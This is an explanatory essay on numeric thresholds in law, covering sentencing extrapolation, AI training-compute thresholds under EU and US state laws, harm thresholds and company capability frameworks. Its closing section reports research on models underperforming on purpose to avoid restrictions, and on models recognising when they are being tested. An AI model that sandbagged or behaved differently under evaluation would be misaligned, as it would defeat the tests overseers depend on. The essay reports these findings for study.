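A smaller seller could be in a very different position. Suppose police find 7,000 images, check a random 400 and judge 288 obscene. That is also 72 per cent, which implies 5,040 obscene images, just above the 5,000 needed for the top tier. But the margin of error is 4.4 points, so the range is about 4,730 to 5,350. On these figures alone, the chance that the true number reaches 5,000 is only about 60 per cent.

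Chinese courts must apply the criminal standard of proof to facts that increase a sentence as well as to guilt, so this seller should get the benefit of the doubt and fall in the middle tier. The police could also check the remaining images. Looking at all 7,000 images for ten seconds each would take less than 20 hours, which is not much work when the result could add years to a sentence.

An American judge could treat the same evidence differently, because a 60 per cent chance meets the more-likely-than-not standard of federal sentencing. For fraud, the sentencing guidelines' commentary requires only a "reasonable estimate" of the loss, which can be the approximate number of victims multiplied by the average loss. For drugs, a judge can approximate the quantity from prices, financial records or the size of a laboratory. The Ninth Circuit used to require stronger proof when a finding had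 an extreme effect on the sentence, but dropped that requirement in *United States v. Lucas* (2024). The main exception is the *Alleyne* rule that facts raising a minimum sentence must go to a jury, as facts raising a statutory maximum generally must.

Appeals courts have still set limits on extrapolation. In *United States v. Shonubi*, customs officers at a New York airport caught Shonubi in 1991 with 103 balloons of heroin in his body. Chemists tested four balloons and estimated that all 103 held 427.4 grams. There was evidence that he had made eight smuggling trips, so the trial judge multiplied by eight and sentenced him for 3,419 grams. The Second Circuit rejected the calculation in 1993. The judge then used data on 117 other smugglers caught at the same airport to estimate a total of between 1,000 and 3,000 grams. The appeals court rejected that too in 1997, because it wanted specific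 evidence about Shonubi's own earlier trips, such as records or admissions.

The four balloons in *Shonubi* were a reasonable guide to the other 99 because they came from the same trip. They showed nothing about the other seven trips, just as 83 chats from one AlienChat user show little about the next user. The AlienChat examiners could generalize more safely because they had sampled 150 users at random. The court in *Shonubi* had evidence from only one of eight trips, the one on which Shonubi was caught.

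## How do compute thresholds for AI work, and where do they miss?

Courts count views, files and victims after somebody has done harm. Some AI laws apply much earlier, when a developer trains a model, and set thresholds for training compute. This is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in FLOP (single operations on decimal numbers). A developer whose total passes the threshold takes on duties, such as testing the model and reporting accidents, even if the developer has done nothing wrong. Current thresholds run from 10²³ to 10²⁶ FLOP.

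### Why regulators count compute

Regulators want to know how dangerous a model could be, but nobody can measure that before the model exists. They can ask about compute in advance, because a developer has to arrange chips and electricity well before a large training run and so knows roughly how much compute it will take.

Compute has also tracked models' ability fairly well. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, calls it a useful proxy because training compute is linked to benchmark scores. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), compute is usually proportional to a model's size multiplied by the number of examples it learns from, so a single threshold can account for both. The Commission accepts that compute is still an imperfect proxy.

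Governments also have practical reasons to base thresholds on compute. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that large training runs need physical sites that draw a great deal of power, so governments can detect them. Governments can also restrict who buys advanced chips. They have no comparable control over algorithms or data.

Few organisations can afford enough compute to exceed the higher thresholds, so a small company or a university department can usually tell quickly that they don't apply to it.

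### Ten thousand chips for thirty days

The European Commission gives developers a formula for estimating compute from their hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips and L is the training time in seconds. H is each chip's peak speed in operations per second, and U is the share of that speed the developer actually gets. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds. Each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the figure the Commission uses for Nvidia's H100, and the developer gets 40 per cent of that:

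10,000 × 2,592,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The run passes the EU's 10²⁵ threshold near the end of the 29th day. It uses 7.2 million chip-hours, which would cost about $14 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Reaching 10²⁶ would take the same chips about 290 days and cost roughly $140 million.

The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30 per cent, since developers often have to make them before training ends. If the estimate is 1.04 × 10²⁵, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.73 to 1.35 × 10²⁵. Any estimate between about 0.77 and 1.43 × 10²⁵ leaves it unclear whether the model is above or below the 10²⁵ threshold. The same problem arose with the seller's estimated 5,040 obscene images, but a mistake there could add years in prison, while a mistake about compute mostly creates compliance work.

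A developer can also work from the model's design. For many language models the compute is roughly

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in the training data. One model in the Commission's examples has 3.8 billion parameters and learned from 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. Another has only 600 million parameters but learned from 36 trillion tokens, which gives 1.3 × 10²³. The second model is about a sixth of the size, yet only the second passes the EU's lower line of 10²³.

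As with views and losses, the total depends on what is counted. The Commission counts compute that contributes to the model's abilities. If a developer has a model write 100 practice answers and trains on the best ten, the compute used to write all 100 counts, unless the data are publicly accessible. Compute used for safety tests doesn't count, nor does compute used for failed experiments that only gave the staff information. Counting has no fixed end, because the Commission treats everything the developer does after the main training run starts as work on the same model.

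### A presumption that developers can contest

The EU AI Act's strictest rules for AI models cover "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". These models have abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and could therefore do damage across the EU. Article 51 presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has such abilities. Its developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

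The 10²⁵ threshold only shifts the burden of proof, whereas 5,000 views are enough to make a case serious under China's defamation rule. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, which may be before training starts. With the notification, it can use actual or forecast benchmark results to argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. It can't argue that its safeguards make the model harmless, because the Commission regards safeguards as part of the developer's duties, not as grounds for exemption. The duties continue to apply while the Commission decides.

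The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The criteria in the Act's Annex XIII include size, benchmark results and number of users. For example, a model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU counts as having a high impact because of its reach.

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model below the compute threshold still counts as having systemic risk if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. But unless the Commission adds other criteria, only the compute threshold triggers the duty to notify. The developer of an unusually efficient model may therefore owe all the other duties for models with systemic risk without having to tell the Commission that the model exists.

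The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, although models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### A number the Commission could change

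Article 51 lets the Commission change the 10²⁵ threshold without a new act of parliament. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany have pressed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also backed a revision. Ansari's paper on hardware cites a proposal by Erben and colleagues to raise the threshold to 10²⁶ and review it periodically.

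LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's plans for the year. Two months later, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey from September 2026, still gives 10²⁵ as the threshold in force.

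The Commission says that "most advanced" does not mean a fixed level of ability and that the standard will change as models improve, but the compute threshold used as a proxy for it has not changed since 2023.

### The lower line, and people who modify models

Another threshold determines which models count as general-purpose. The Act defines these as models that can competently do a wide range of tasks. The Commission's 2025 guidelines translate this into training compute above 10²³ FLOP plus the ability to generate text or speech, or to produce images or video from text. Developers of these models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models.

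The 10²³ FLOP threshold has exceptions in both directions. The rules don't cover a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP only to transcribe speech, because its task is too narrow. They do cover a model below the threshold if, exceptionally, it can perform a wide range of tasks. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison, records that the draft guidelines set the threshold at 10²². The Commission changed it after deciding that several of the models behind the draft figure, built by academics and research charities, were not typical of what the Act should cover. It published its sample of eight models and its arithmetic, so anyone can check the reasoning. Sun Jungong, by contrast, referred only to "empirical study" when defending China's threshold of 500 reposts.

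Companies often adapt somebody else's model. The European Commission holds them responsible for the result if the adaptation used more than a third of the compute that trained the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the adaptation would have to use more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that adaptations will pass this threshold only in exceptional circumstances.

A relative test suits training because a larger model takes more compute to train on the same new examples. Under a fixed FLOP threshold, the same change would count as minor in a small model and major in a large one.

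### California and New York

Both US state laws set their threshold at 10²⁶ operations. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the same number, requiring developers to report larger training runs to the federal government. It also covered the operators of computing clusters that could do 10²⁰ operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10²⁶ operations in under 12 days. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

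California's SB 53 (text in AGORA's database entry *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the original run and any later fine-tuning (further training on new examples) or other material changes by the developer. Anyone who trains such a model must publish basic information about it on release and report serious safety incidents. A "large frontier developer", with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk.

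Revenue here includes affiliates' revenue, so a company can't get below the line by moving its sales into a sister company. But money from investors isn't revenue, so a start-up that has raised billions and sold little can train a frontier model without becoming a large developer.

New York's RAISE Act began with a different test. A bill on the State Senate site required both more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million in compute costs. Requiring both made the rule narrower, as it does in the US copyright felony, and the rule would have narrowed further as computing got cheaper. The bill also covered models distilled from a frontier model, meaning smaller models trained on a larger one's output.

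According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment replaced a compute-based definition of large developers with a revenue-based one. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now matches California's law on compute and revenue, and no longer has a clause on distillation. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The attorney general can seek penalties only from large developers, so a developer's exposure to fines in New York depends more on the revenue figure than on the compute figure.

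| Rule | Line | What follows | Can it reach a model below the line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines (2025) | More than 10²³ FLOP, and generates text, speech, images or video | Documentation and copyright duties | Yes, if the model is general |
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk, with safety duties | Yes, on its abilities or by designation |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Publication and incident reports, and more above $500 million in revenue | No |
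| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Much the same, with faster incident reports | No |
| US executive order (2023, rescinded 2025) | More than 10²⁶ operations | Reports to the federal government | No longer applies |

### How many models are over the lines?

Epoch AI has identified 33 models from twelve developers that were trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP. Its list stops around mid-2025, so the number must be higher by now. Another 22 models probably fall below that threshold, but Epoch can't rule out that they exceed it.

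Only two models on the list, xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10²⁶) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10²⁶), have compute figures above 10²⁶. The Claude figure is speculative, and Epoch's range for it starts at half the threshold. Eight of the 33 models have no figure.

Those numbers help to explain the argument over the EU line. The French company Mistral has two models on the list, at about 1.1 and 2.1 × 10²⁵. A line at 10²⁶ would have excluded both, along with almost every other model that has a figure. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ by the end of 2028. If the line stays there, a class meant for the most advanced models would by then include many ordinary ones.

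The count is also imprecise, because developers publish little about training and Epoch often has to estimate compute from benchmark scores. When Epoch tested this method on models whose compute was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It rates only nine of its 25 figures as high-precision. Inflection, an AI company, said it had trained Inflection-2.5 with 40 per cent of GPT-4's compute. Using Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, that comes to 8.4 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold. Epoch nevertheless lists the model at 10²⁵ because it outperforms an earlier Inflection model trained with that much.

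### The same ability for less compute

The main weakness of a compute line is that developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less training. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If the factor is r, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take less than 10²⁵ after t years, where

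t = ln 10 / ln r

At a factor of 3, t is about two years and one month, and at 60 it is less than seven months. The range is too wide to predict how long a particular threshold will stay useful, but even two years is short by the standards of legislation.

The compute used in the largest training runs doubles about every six months, according to Ansari's hardware paper. At that rate, it grows from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations in about 20 months.

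These two trends call for opposite corrections. As training runs grow, a fixed threshold covers more and more models that are no longer near the frontier, which is a reason to raise it. As the compute needed for a given ability falls, models below the threshold can do things that once worried lawmakers, which is a reason to lower it. The choice depends on what the law is for. If it is meant to follow the most advanced models, whatever they can do, the French and German governments have a good case for raising the threshold. If it is meant to catch models that could help someone build a weapon, raising the threshold makes things worse, because it exempts more models whose abilities are just as dangerous despite needing less compute.

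The EU's definition refers to the most advanced models, which favours raising the compute threshold. California's legislature took the same approach, but said in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks too, and that further legislation might then be necessary.

### Computation in use

The other weakness is that these thresholds ignore the compute that developers and customers spend running a model after training. A model can do better on a hard problem if it reasons for longer, or makes many attempts and keeps the best. Ansari's *Beyond Training* says that an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ in one that uses more compute when it runs. The survey found that the EU Act, the rescinded US order and the UK's voluntary code all ignore this compute. The California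 and New York definitions also leave it out, since they count only training and later changes to the model.

Including the compute spent using a model in the total would not be simple. The 6 in the formula 6 × P × D covers reading each token, which takes about 2 operations per parameter, and learning from it, which takes about 4. Using a model requires only reading, so it takes as much compute as training once the model has processed about three times as many tokens as it was trained on. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens would reach that point after processing 45 trillion. A service with 100 million users, each receiving 5,000 tokens a day, would process that many in 90 days.

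The total compute used to run a model would mostly measure how popular the model is, as follower counts do. Ability depends on how much compute goes into one task, which the developer may not control, because a customer can choose to use a hundred times the usual amount on a single question. Monitoring every request for signs of heavy use would also raise privacy problems that monitoring a training run does not.

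A model is much easier to run than to train. Barnett notes that training may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while a single cluster of a few chips can run the finished model. Counting compute works best when the activity is large and concentrated, so it suits training better than use.

### Four ways to end up below a line

Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos describe four techniques that can give a developer a more capable model without crossing a training threshold. *Beyond Training* summarises them as adapting a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, enlarging a model, and using more compute when the model runs. Developers have ordinary commercial reasons to use all four. The legal question is which of them the law's counting rules already cover.

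| Technique | EU reply | California and New York reply |
|---|---|---|
| Adapting a smaller model | Adds the developer's own later training; another firm answers only if it adds more than a third | Add the original run and the developer's later changes |
| Reusing parts of existing models | Adds the compute that trained the reused parts | No express rule |
| Enlarging a model | Adds the smaller model's training | Probably add it, as a material change |
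| More compute in use | Not counted, but the Commission can designate the model | Not counted |

Adding up training compute works well when one developer does all the training, but it leaves a gap when unrelated developers each do part of it. Suppose a company releases a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and an unrelated firm adapts it with another 2.5 × 10²⁴. The adapted model has taken 1.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is over the threshold. But the second firm added only 28 per cent of the original amount, so the Commission would not normally treat it as the model's provider, and the first company's total is still 9 × 10²⁴. If the second firm had added 3.5 × 10²⁴, it would have become the provider and would have had to count the whole 1.25 × 10²⁵. Chinese defamation law has a similar gap when unconnected people each write their own version of a lie.

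The EU rule on reused parts has an exception for distillation. The developer of the smaller model counts the compute used to train it and to produce private training data for it, but not the compute that trained its larger "parent". A model with a total of 3 × 10²⁴ therefore stays well below the 10²⁵ threshold, even if its parent was trained with ten times the threshold.

Without the exception, the total for a tiny model that could only sort emails would include all the compute used to train the large model it was distilled from. New York's earlier bill would have covered distilled models, and I think lawmakers gave up something useful when they dropped that clause, since distillation is one of the least compute-intensive ways to pass ability from one model to another.

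Even if a rule counts all the compute used to develop a model, efficient techniques can keep the model below the threshold. Suppose that enlarging a small model takes 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in all, while training the same large model from scratch would have taken 1.5 × 10²⁵. If the threshold lies between those figures and the developer accurately reports 8 × 10²⁴, the rule will correctly leave the model out.

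A developer could also split one training run among several sites or cloud companies, as some bank customers split deposits. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) conclude in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that newer methods make this more feasible and harder to detect, though they are unsure how likely anyone is to try it.

### Has anyone stayed below a line on purpose?

Published compute figures can't show whether developers keep models just under the thresholds. The usual test would be to look for a cluster of models just below 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP, but Epoch's list of 33 includes only models above 10²⁵, so it can't show a cluster below that line. A fuller list would not help much, because the typical error is a factor of 2.2. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP could be listed anywhere between about 4 × 10²⁴ and 2 × 10²⁵, and errors that large would hide a real cluster.

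The French research on firms with 49 employees succeeded because researchers could compare payroll records with tax returns. Regulators don't routinely have a second record like this for compute. Ansari's hardware paper found that the EU, the US and the UK had all relied on developers' own reports, with no independent technical way to check them. Cloud companies already log chip-hours for billing, and those logs could serve as a second record, but they don't cover developers who own their chips.

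Motive would be harder still to establish. Companies make small models whether or not a law applies, because small models are cheaper to run. Epoch thinks OpenAI's "mini" reasoning models are probably under 10²⁵ simply because they are small. Proof that a company had deliberately stayed under a threshold would probably have to come from inside the company, much as the evidence against Michael Smith came from his own emails, in which he explained his streaming fraud.

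A developer at the 10²⁶ threshold has little reason to train a weaker model to stay below it, because it is already spending something like $140 million on compute and the US duties consist largely of publishing and reporting. A smaller European developer near 10²⁵ has more reason to do so, because evaluations and risk assessments take up a larger share of its budget. The Commission's power to designate a model below the threshold reduces the benefit of stopping short, but only if the Commission notices the model.

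### A fixed line or a first filter?

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, made the best-known case against these rules in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that a fixed threshold assumes a stable relationship between compute and risk, when that relationship is uncertain and keeps changing. According to the summary in Ansari's *Beyond Training*, she also argues that more compute does not reliably mean more risk, because much depends on how people use a model. Hooker proposes adjusting thresholds as the field changes, for example by setting them relative to other recent models, and combining compute with other measures of risk.

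Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study AI governance, defended compute thresholds the same year in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They accept that compute is a crude proxy, and want it used as a first filter for finding models worth a closer look, not to decide what safety measures a developer must take. Compute suits that job because developers can easily measure it before training and outsiders can at least partly check it.

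Neither side thinks that 10²⁵ FLOP makes a model dangerous. They disagree about how much it matters that a crude threshold misclassifies some models, which depends on what happens to those models. If crossing the threshold only leads to closer review, the developer of a harmless model spends some time on paperwork. Missing a dangerous model below the threshold is worse, because nobody is given a reason to examine it.

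The EU has arguably built something close to the filter that Heim and Koessler describe. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model should not be covered, and the Commission can designate a model below it. Hooker's objection to the EU rule is then mainly that the number is out of date. The objection is stronger against California and New York, where compute alone decides whether a model is a frontier model. An efficient model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP falls outside both laws whatever it can do, and no official can add it. Britain's AI Security Institute uses no threshold and tests models by agreement with developers, which avoids the problem of an outdated number but depends on their continued cooperation.

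California does at least require its Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether to change the definitions. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance if a definition covers them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Compute meets these criteria better than almost anything else a legislature might count, because a model's abilities are hard to know in advance and expensive to test. The department can only advise, so the 10²⁶ threshold will stay until the legislature votes to change it.

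## How do laws and companies set capability and harm thresholds for AI?

California and New York use training compute to decide which developers their AI laws cover. The laws then use a harm threshold, a number of casualties or dollars at which harm counts as catastrophic, to determine what those developers must guard against. AI companies mostly use their own capability thresholds, under which a commitment takes effect once a model can perform a specified dangerous or powerful task.

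### More than 50 people, or $1 billion

Under California's SB 53, which AGORA reproduces, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

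Unlike a count of reposts or victims, this threshold usually applies before anyone is harmed, because large developers must assess and manage the risk in advance. The Act sets no numeric threshold for probability. If a developer expects a 90 per cent chance of an accident that kills 40 people, the risk falls outside the definition, although the expected toll is 36 deaths. A one-in-200 chance of killing 60 people, with an expected toll of 0.3 deaths, falls inside it if a court considers that chance "material".

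The figures also affect which incidents developers must report. A developer has 15 days to tell the state about a "critical safety incident", but most types of incident on the Act's list don't depend on the figures. One injury is enough if it results from the developer losing control of the model or from someone stealing its weights, the numbers that training produces. The Act sets no similar lower threshold for financial harm, so if an unsupervised model stole $900 million without injuring anyone or deceiving its developer, the developer would apparently have nothing to report.

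California lawmakers lowered the casualty figure during drafting, from more than 100 people in an Assembly committee analysis of an earlier version to more than 50 in a later Assembly analysis. New York's original RAISE Act defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage, according to a summary on Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' articles. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amended Act uses California's figures.

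| Law or bill | Deaths or serious injuries | Damage | What the figure does |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | "Mass casualties", with no number | $500 million | Defines harms that developers must take care to prevent |
| California SB 53, earlier draft | More than 100 | More than $1 billion | Defines risks that developers must manage |
| California SB 53, as enacted | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | The same |
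| New York RAISE Act, original | At least 100 | At least $1 billion | Defines harms that developers must test for |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Defines risks that developers must manage |
| Illinois SB 3444 (2026 bill) | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | Shields developers from liability |

SB 53's findings give no reason for choosing 50 people or $1 billion. The yearly review covers only the Act's definitions of models and developers, so inflation will lower the real value of the $1 billion threshold unless the legislature raises it.

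### A threshold that protects the developer

The Illinois bill in the table instead uses its figures to limit developers' liability. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026), the developer of a frontier model would not be liable for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. To qualify for this protection, the developer must also have published safety and transparency reports, according to Tolomia's *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (2026). A critical harm means at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, at least $1 billion in property damage, or someone's use of AI to develop a weapon of mass destruction.

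If a careless developer's model injured 99 people who could each win $1 million in an ordinary negligence suit, the developer would face $99 million in damages. With one more victim, it would owe nothing to any of them. In court, the developer would want to prove that the harm was larger than the victims claimed, and the victims' lawyers would want to keep the total below 100. Kolber's objection to bumpy laws concerns penalties that jump too sharply as conduct gets worse, but here damages would fall to zero as the harm increased.

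One argument for such a shield is that a catastrophe could bankrupt any company, so the state would have to deal with it anyway. The closest precedent is probably the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits the US nuclear industry's liability for an accident. But that law combines the limit with compulsory insurance and an industry-wide fund for victims, who would bear the loss under a shield alone.

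The bill went to a state senate committee in February 2026. Experts told Fortune (2026) in April that it was unlikely to pass. Anthropic backed a different Illinois bill, SB 3261, which would require incident reports for risks to 50 or more people. That bill would also make developers liable when a model causes a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress, with no minimum number of children.

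### What a single incident leaves out

MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes an earlier draft of SB 53 that covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". The enacted version keeps only "single incident". The words lawmakers removed nearly match the Model Penal Code language that lets courts add up a thief's small thefts.

SB 53 doesn't define "incident", and this matters most for fraud. The Act's list of conduct includes theft by false pretense, which means obtaining property by lying, so fraud that a model commits without supervision is the kind of conduct it covers. Suppose a model runs a scam for 200 days and takes $200 from each of six million people, for a total of $1.2 billion. Whether those losses meet the Act's $1 billion threshold depends on whether the thefts count as a single incident.

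| What counts as one incident | Loss | Compared with $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| One victim's loss | $200 | 0.00002% |
| One day of the scam | $6 million | 0.6% |
| The whole scam | $1.2 billion | 120% |

Insurance law shows how hard a word like "incident" can be to apply. After two planes destroyed the World Trade Center in 2001, its leaseholder and insurers disputed whether the attack was one "occurrence" or two, because the policies paid up to a limit for each occurrence. In 2004, one jury found a single occurrence under most of the policies it considered, and another found two under policies with different wording. A prosecutor could argue that the 200-day scam was one incident because one model ran it under one instruction. But the developer could point out that lawmakers removed a phrase covering schemes from the bill.

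The fraud is even further from the threshold if people commit it. If 10,000 criminals each use the same model to steal $120,000, the victims lose the same $1.2 billion. But each criminal supervises his own fraud, so the model is acting under human oversight, and 10,000 unconnected frauds would hardly count as one incident.

Ordinary mistakes are a good reason not to add up every harm, but they don't justify narrowing SB 53's wording. A service with 500 million users passes $1 billion if each user loses $2 to its mistakes, and few people would call that a catastrophe. SB 53 already excludes ordinary mistakes, because they are not on its list of conduct. The earlier wording would have covered a single organised scam without covering every user's bad advice. Lawmakers may have wanted a simpler test for developers, who have only 15 days to decide whether to report. According to Cooley, New York's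 amendment also specifies harm from a single incident.

### Thresholds that companies write for themselves

SB 53 lets each large frontier developer set its own capability thresholds instead of listing the abilities that make a model dangerous. The developer must publish a framework describing how it defines and assesses those thresholds, and then follow it. If it doesn't follow the framework, it can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A company can therefore break the law by ignoring a strict threshold, even though it would have complied by writing a looser one and following it.

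Such frameworks existed before the law. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. They typically cover weapons, cyberattacks and AI that can do AI research. For each area, the company describes a worrying ability, tests for it, and commits to having safeguards in place once a model has it.

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic asked people to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those who had the model's help scored 63 per cent on average, while those who had only the internet scored 25 per cent. Anthropic's threshold concerned significant help to people with basic technical training, and the company could neither confirm nor rule out that the model had crossed it. It therefore released the model with stricter protections, including filters on dangerous requests and tighter security for the weights.

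Company staff ran the test and judged the result. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, an advisory group of staff reviews the evidence and recommends what to do, and the company's leaders decide, subject to oversight by a board committee. SB 53 leaves that decision to the company, but a developer must publish a summary of its assessments with each new model and disclose how far outsiders took part. If it materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

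A capability test also comes late, because the model has to exist before anyone can test it. Barnett argues that nobody could reliably verify the deletion of a dangerous model, since its files are easy to copy, and notes that the best openly available models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap hard drive. A test before release can still keep a model from the public, but it can do less about theft or how the company's own staff use the model in the meantime.

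### Has AI sped up AI research?

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that greatly accelerates AI progress. On 10 November 2026, in an amended S-1, the filing a company makes with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, Anthropic declared that it had met this threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall pace, not on what it had observed current models do. The policy allows this because the threshold covers expected as well as observed acceleration.

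Anthropic had been more reassuring earlier in the year. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models independently of their developers, reviewed what Anthropic's February risk report said about automated research and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. Part of the evidence was a survey of staff who used the model, and METR criticised its sample size, its framing and the coarseness of its questions. METR's own 2025 trial had shown that such judgements can be wrong. Experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20 per cent faster when they had actually been 19 per cent slower.

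METR then got much better access. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. METR based this estimate on past progress. Five days later, Anthropic declared its threshold met based on expectations.

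These statements can both be true, because "acceleration" has several meanings. Anthropic has reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. One common economic model combines coding and other work like this:

output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of research time that coding took before AI. If β is 0.5 and other work stays the same, eight times the code multiplies a researcher's output by 8^0.5, or about 2.8. If β is 0.3, the multiplier is about 1.9. Progress also depends on compute, which AI agents don't supply, so the speed-up of the whole company's research should be smaller. When Anthropic released its Mythos model, it estimated that this speed-up was well below twofold. A company that can choose which of these measures to use has a lot of discretion over when it has crossed a threshold.

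A threshold that depends on expectation has an advantage because safeguards take time to build. If progress doubles in speed, a company that assesses its models every six months sees what used to be a year of progress between assessments. But expectations are hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but could only describe much of the evidence behind them.

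### The higher biology line

In the second decision that month, by contrast, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher biology threshold, which concerns help with novel chemical or biological weapons. It had already treated an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, as reaching the lower threshold, which concerns help with weapons that already exist.

Much depends on what counts as "novel." A biologist could argue either way about a known pathogen with one changed gene. Testing is also harder than at the lower threshold, where testers can compare a model's instructions for making a known agent with what experts already know. Nobody can safely make an unknown agent to see whether a model's design would work, so testers have to use substitutes, such as harmless design problems, and then argue about what success implies.

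Zvi Mowshowitz, an AI commentator, agreed with Anthropic's judgement in a November 2026 post on the new models, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. This doubt is serious because such warning is the main thing a capability threshold should provide.

### What a test can miss

A model can fail a test because it lacks an ability or because the testers didn't try hard enough to bring it out. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 2 per cent of its attempts. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is

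1 − (1 − 0.02)^k

If a model succeeds in 2 per cent of its attempts at a task, a team that gives it ten attempts has about an 18 per cent chance of seeing a success, so about four teams in five would report that the model can't do the task. With 200 attempts the chance is about 98 per cent. A threshold based on whether a model "can" do something therefore depends on an unstated number of attempts. The result also depends on the time limit, instructions and tools. Someone who steals a model or misuses it over many months may put in far more effort than testers could before a release date, so a negative result gives only a lower limit on what the model can do.

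Tests also depend on a model behaving the same way whether or not people are testing it. In December 2024 Apollo Research, a group that studies deception by AI models, told several models to pursue a goal and let them find a document about an arithmetic test. According to the document, the developers would remove the model's arithmetic skills if it scored high. Some models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then gave wrong answers to questions they could have answered correctly. A capability threshold gives a model with its own goals a similar reason to score badly, because a high score brings restrictions.

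A model can only adjust its behaviour this way if it can recognise a test. In 2025, Needham and colleagues measured how well models could tell test transcripts from transcripts of ordinary use. For a random pair with one of each, the best model rated the test transcript as more test-like about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and about 92 per cent for people. Newer models have probably improved on that. Testers can check a model's written reasoning for signs that it has recognised a test, or train a copy on the task so that it shows what it can do, but training requires access that companies don't always give to outsiders.

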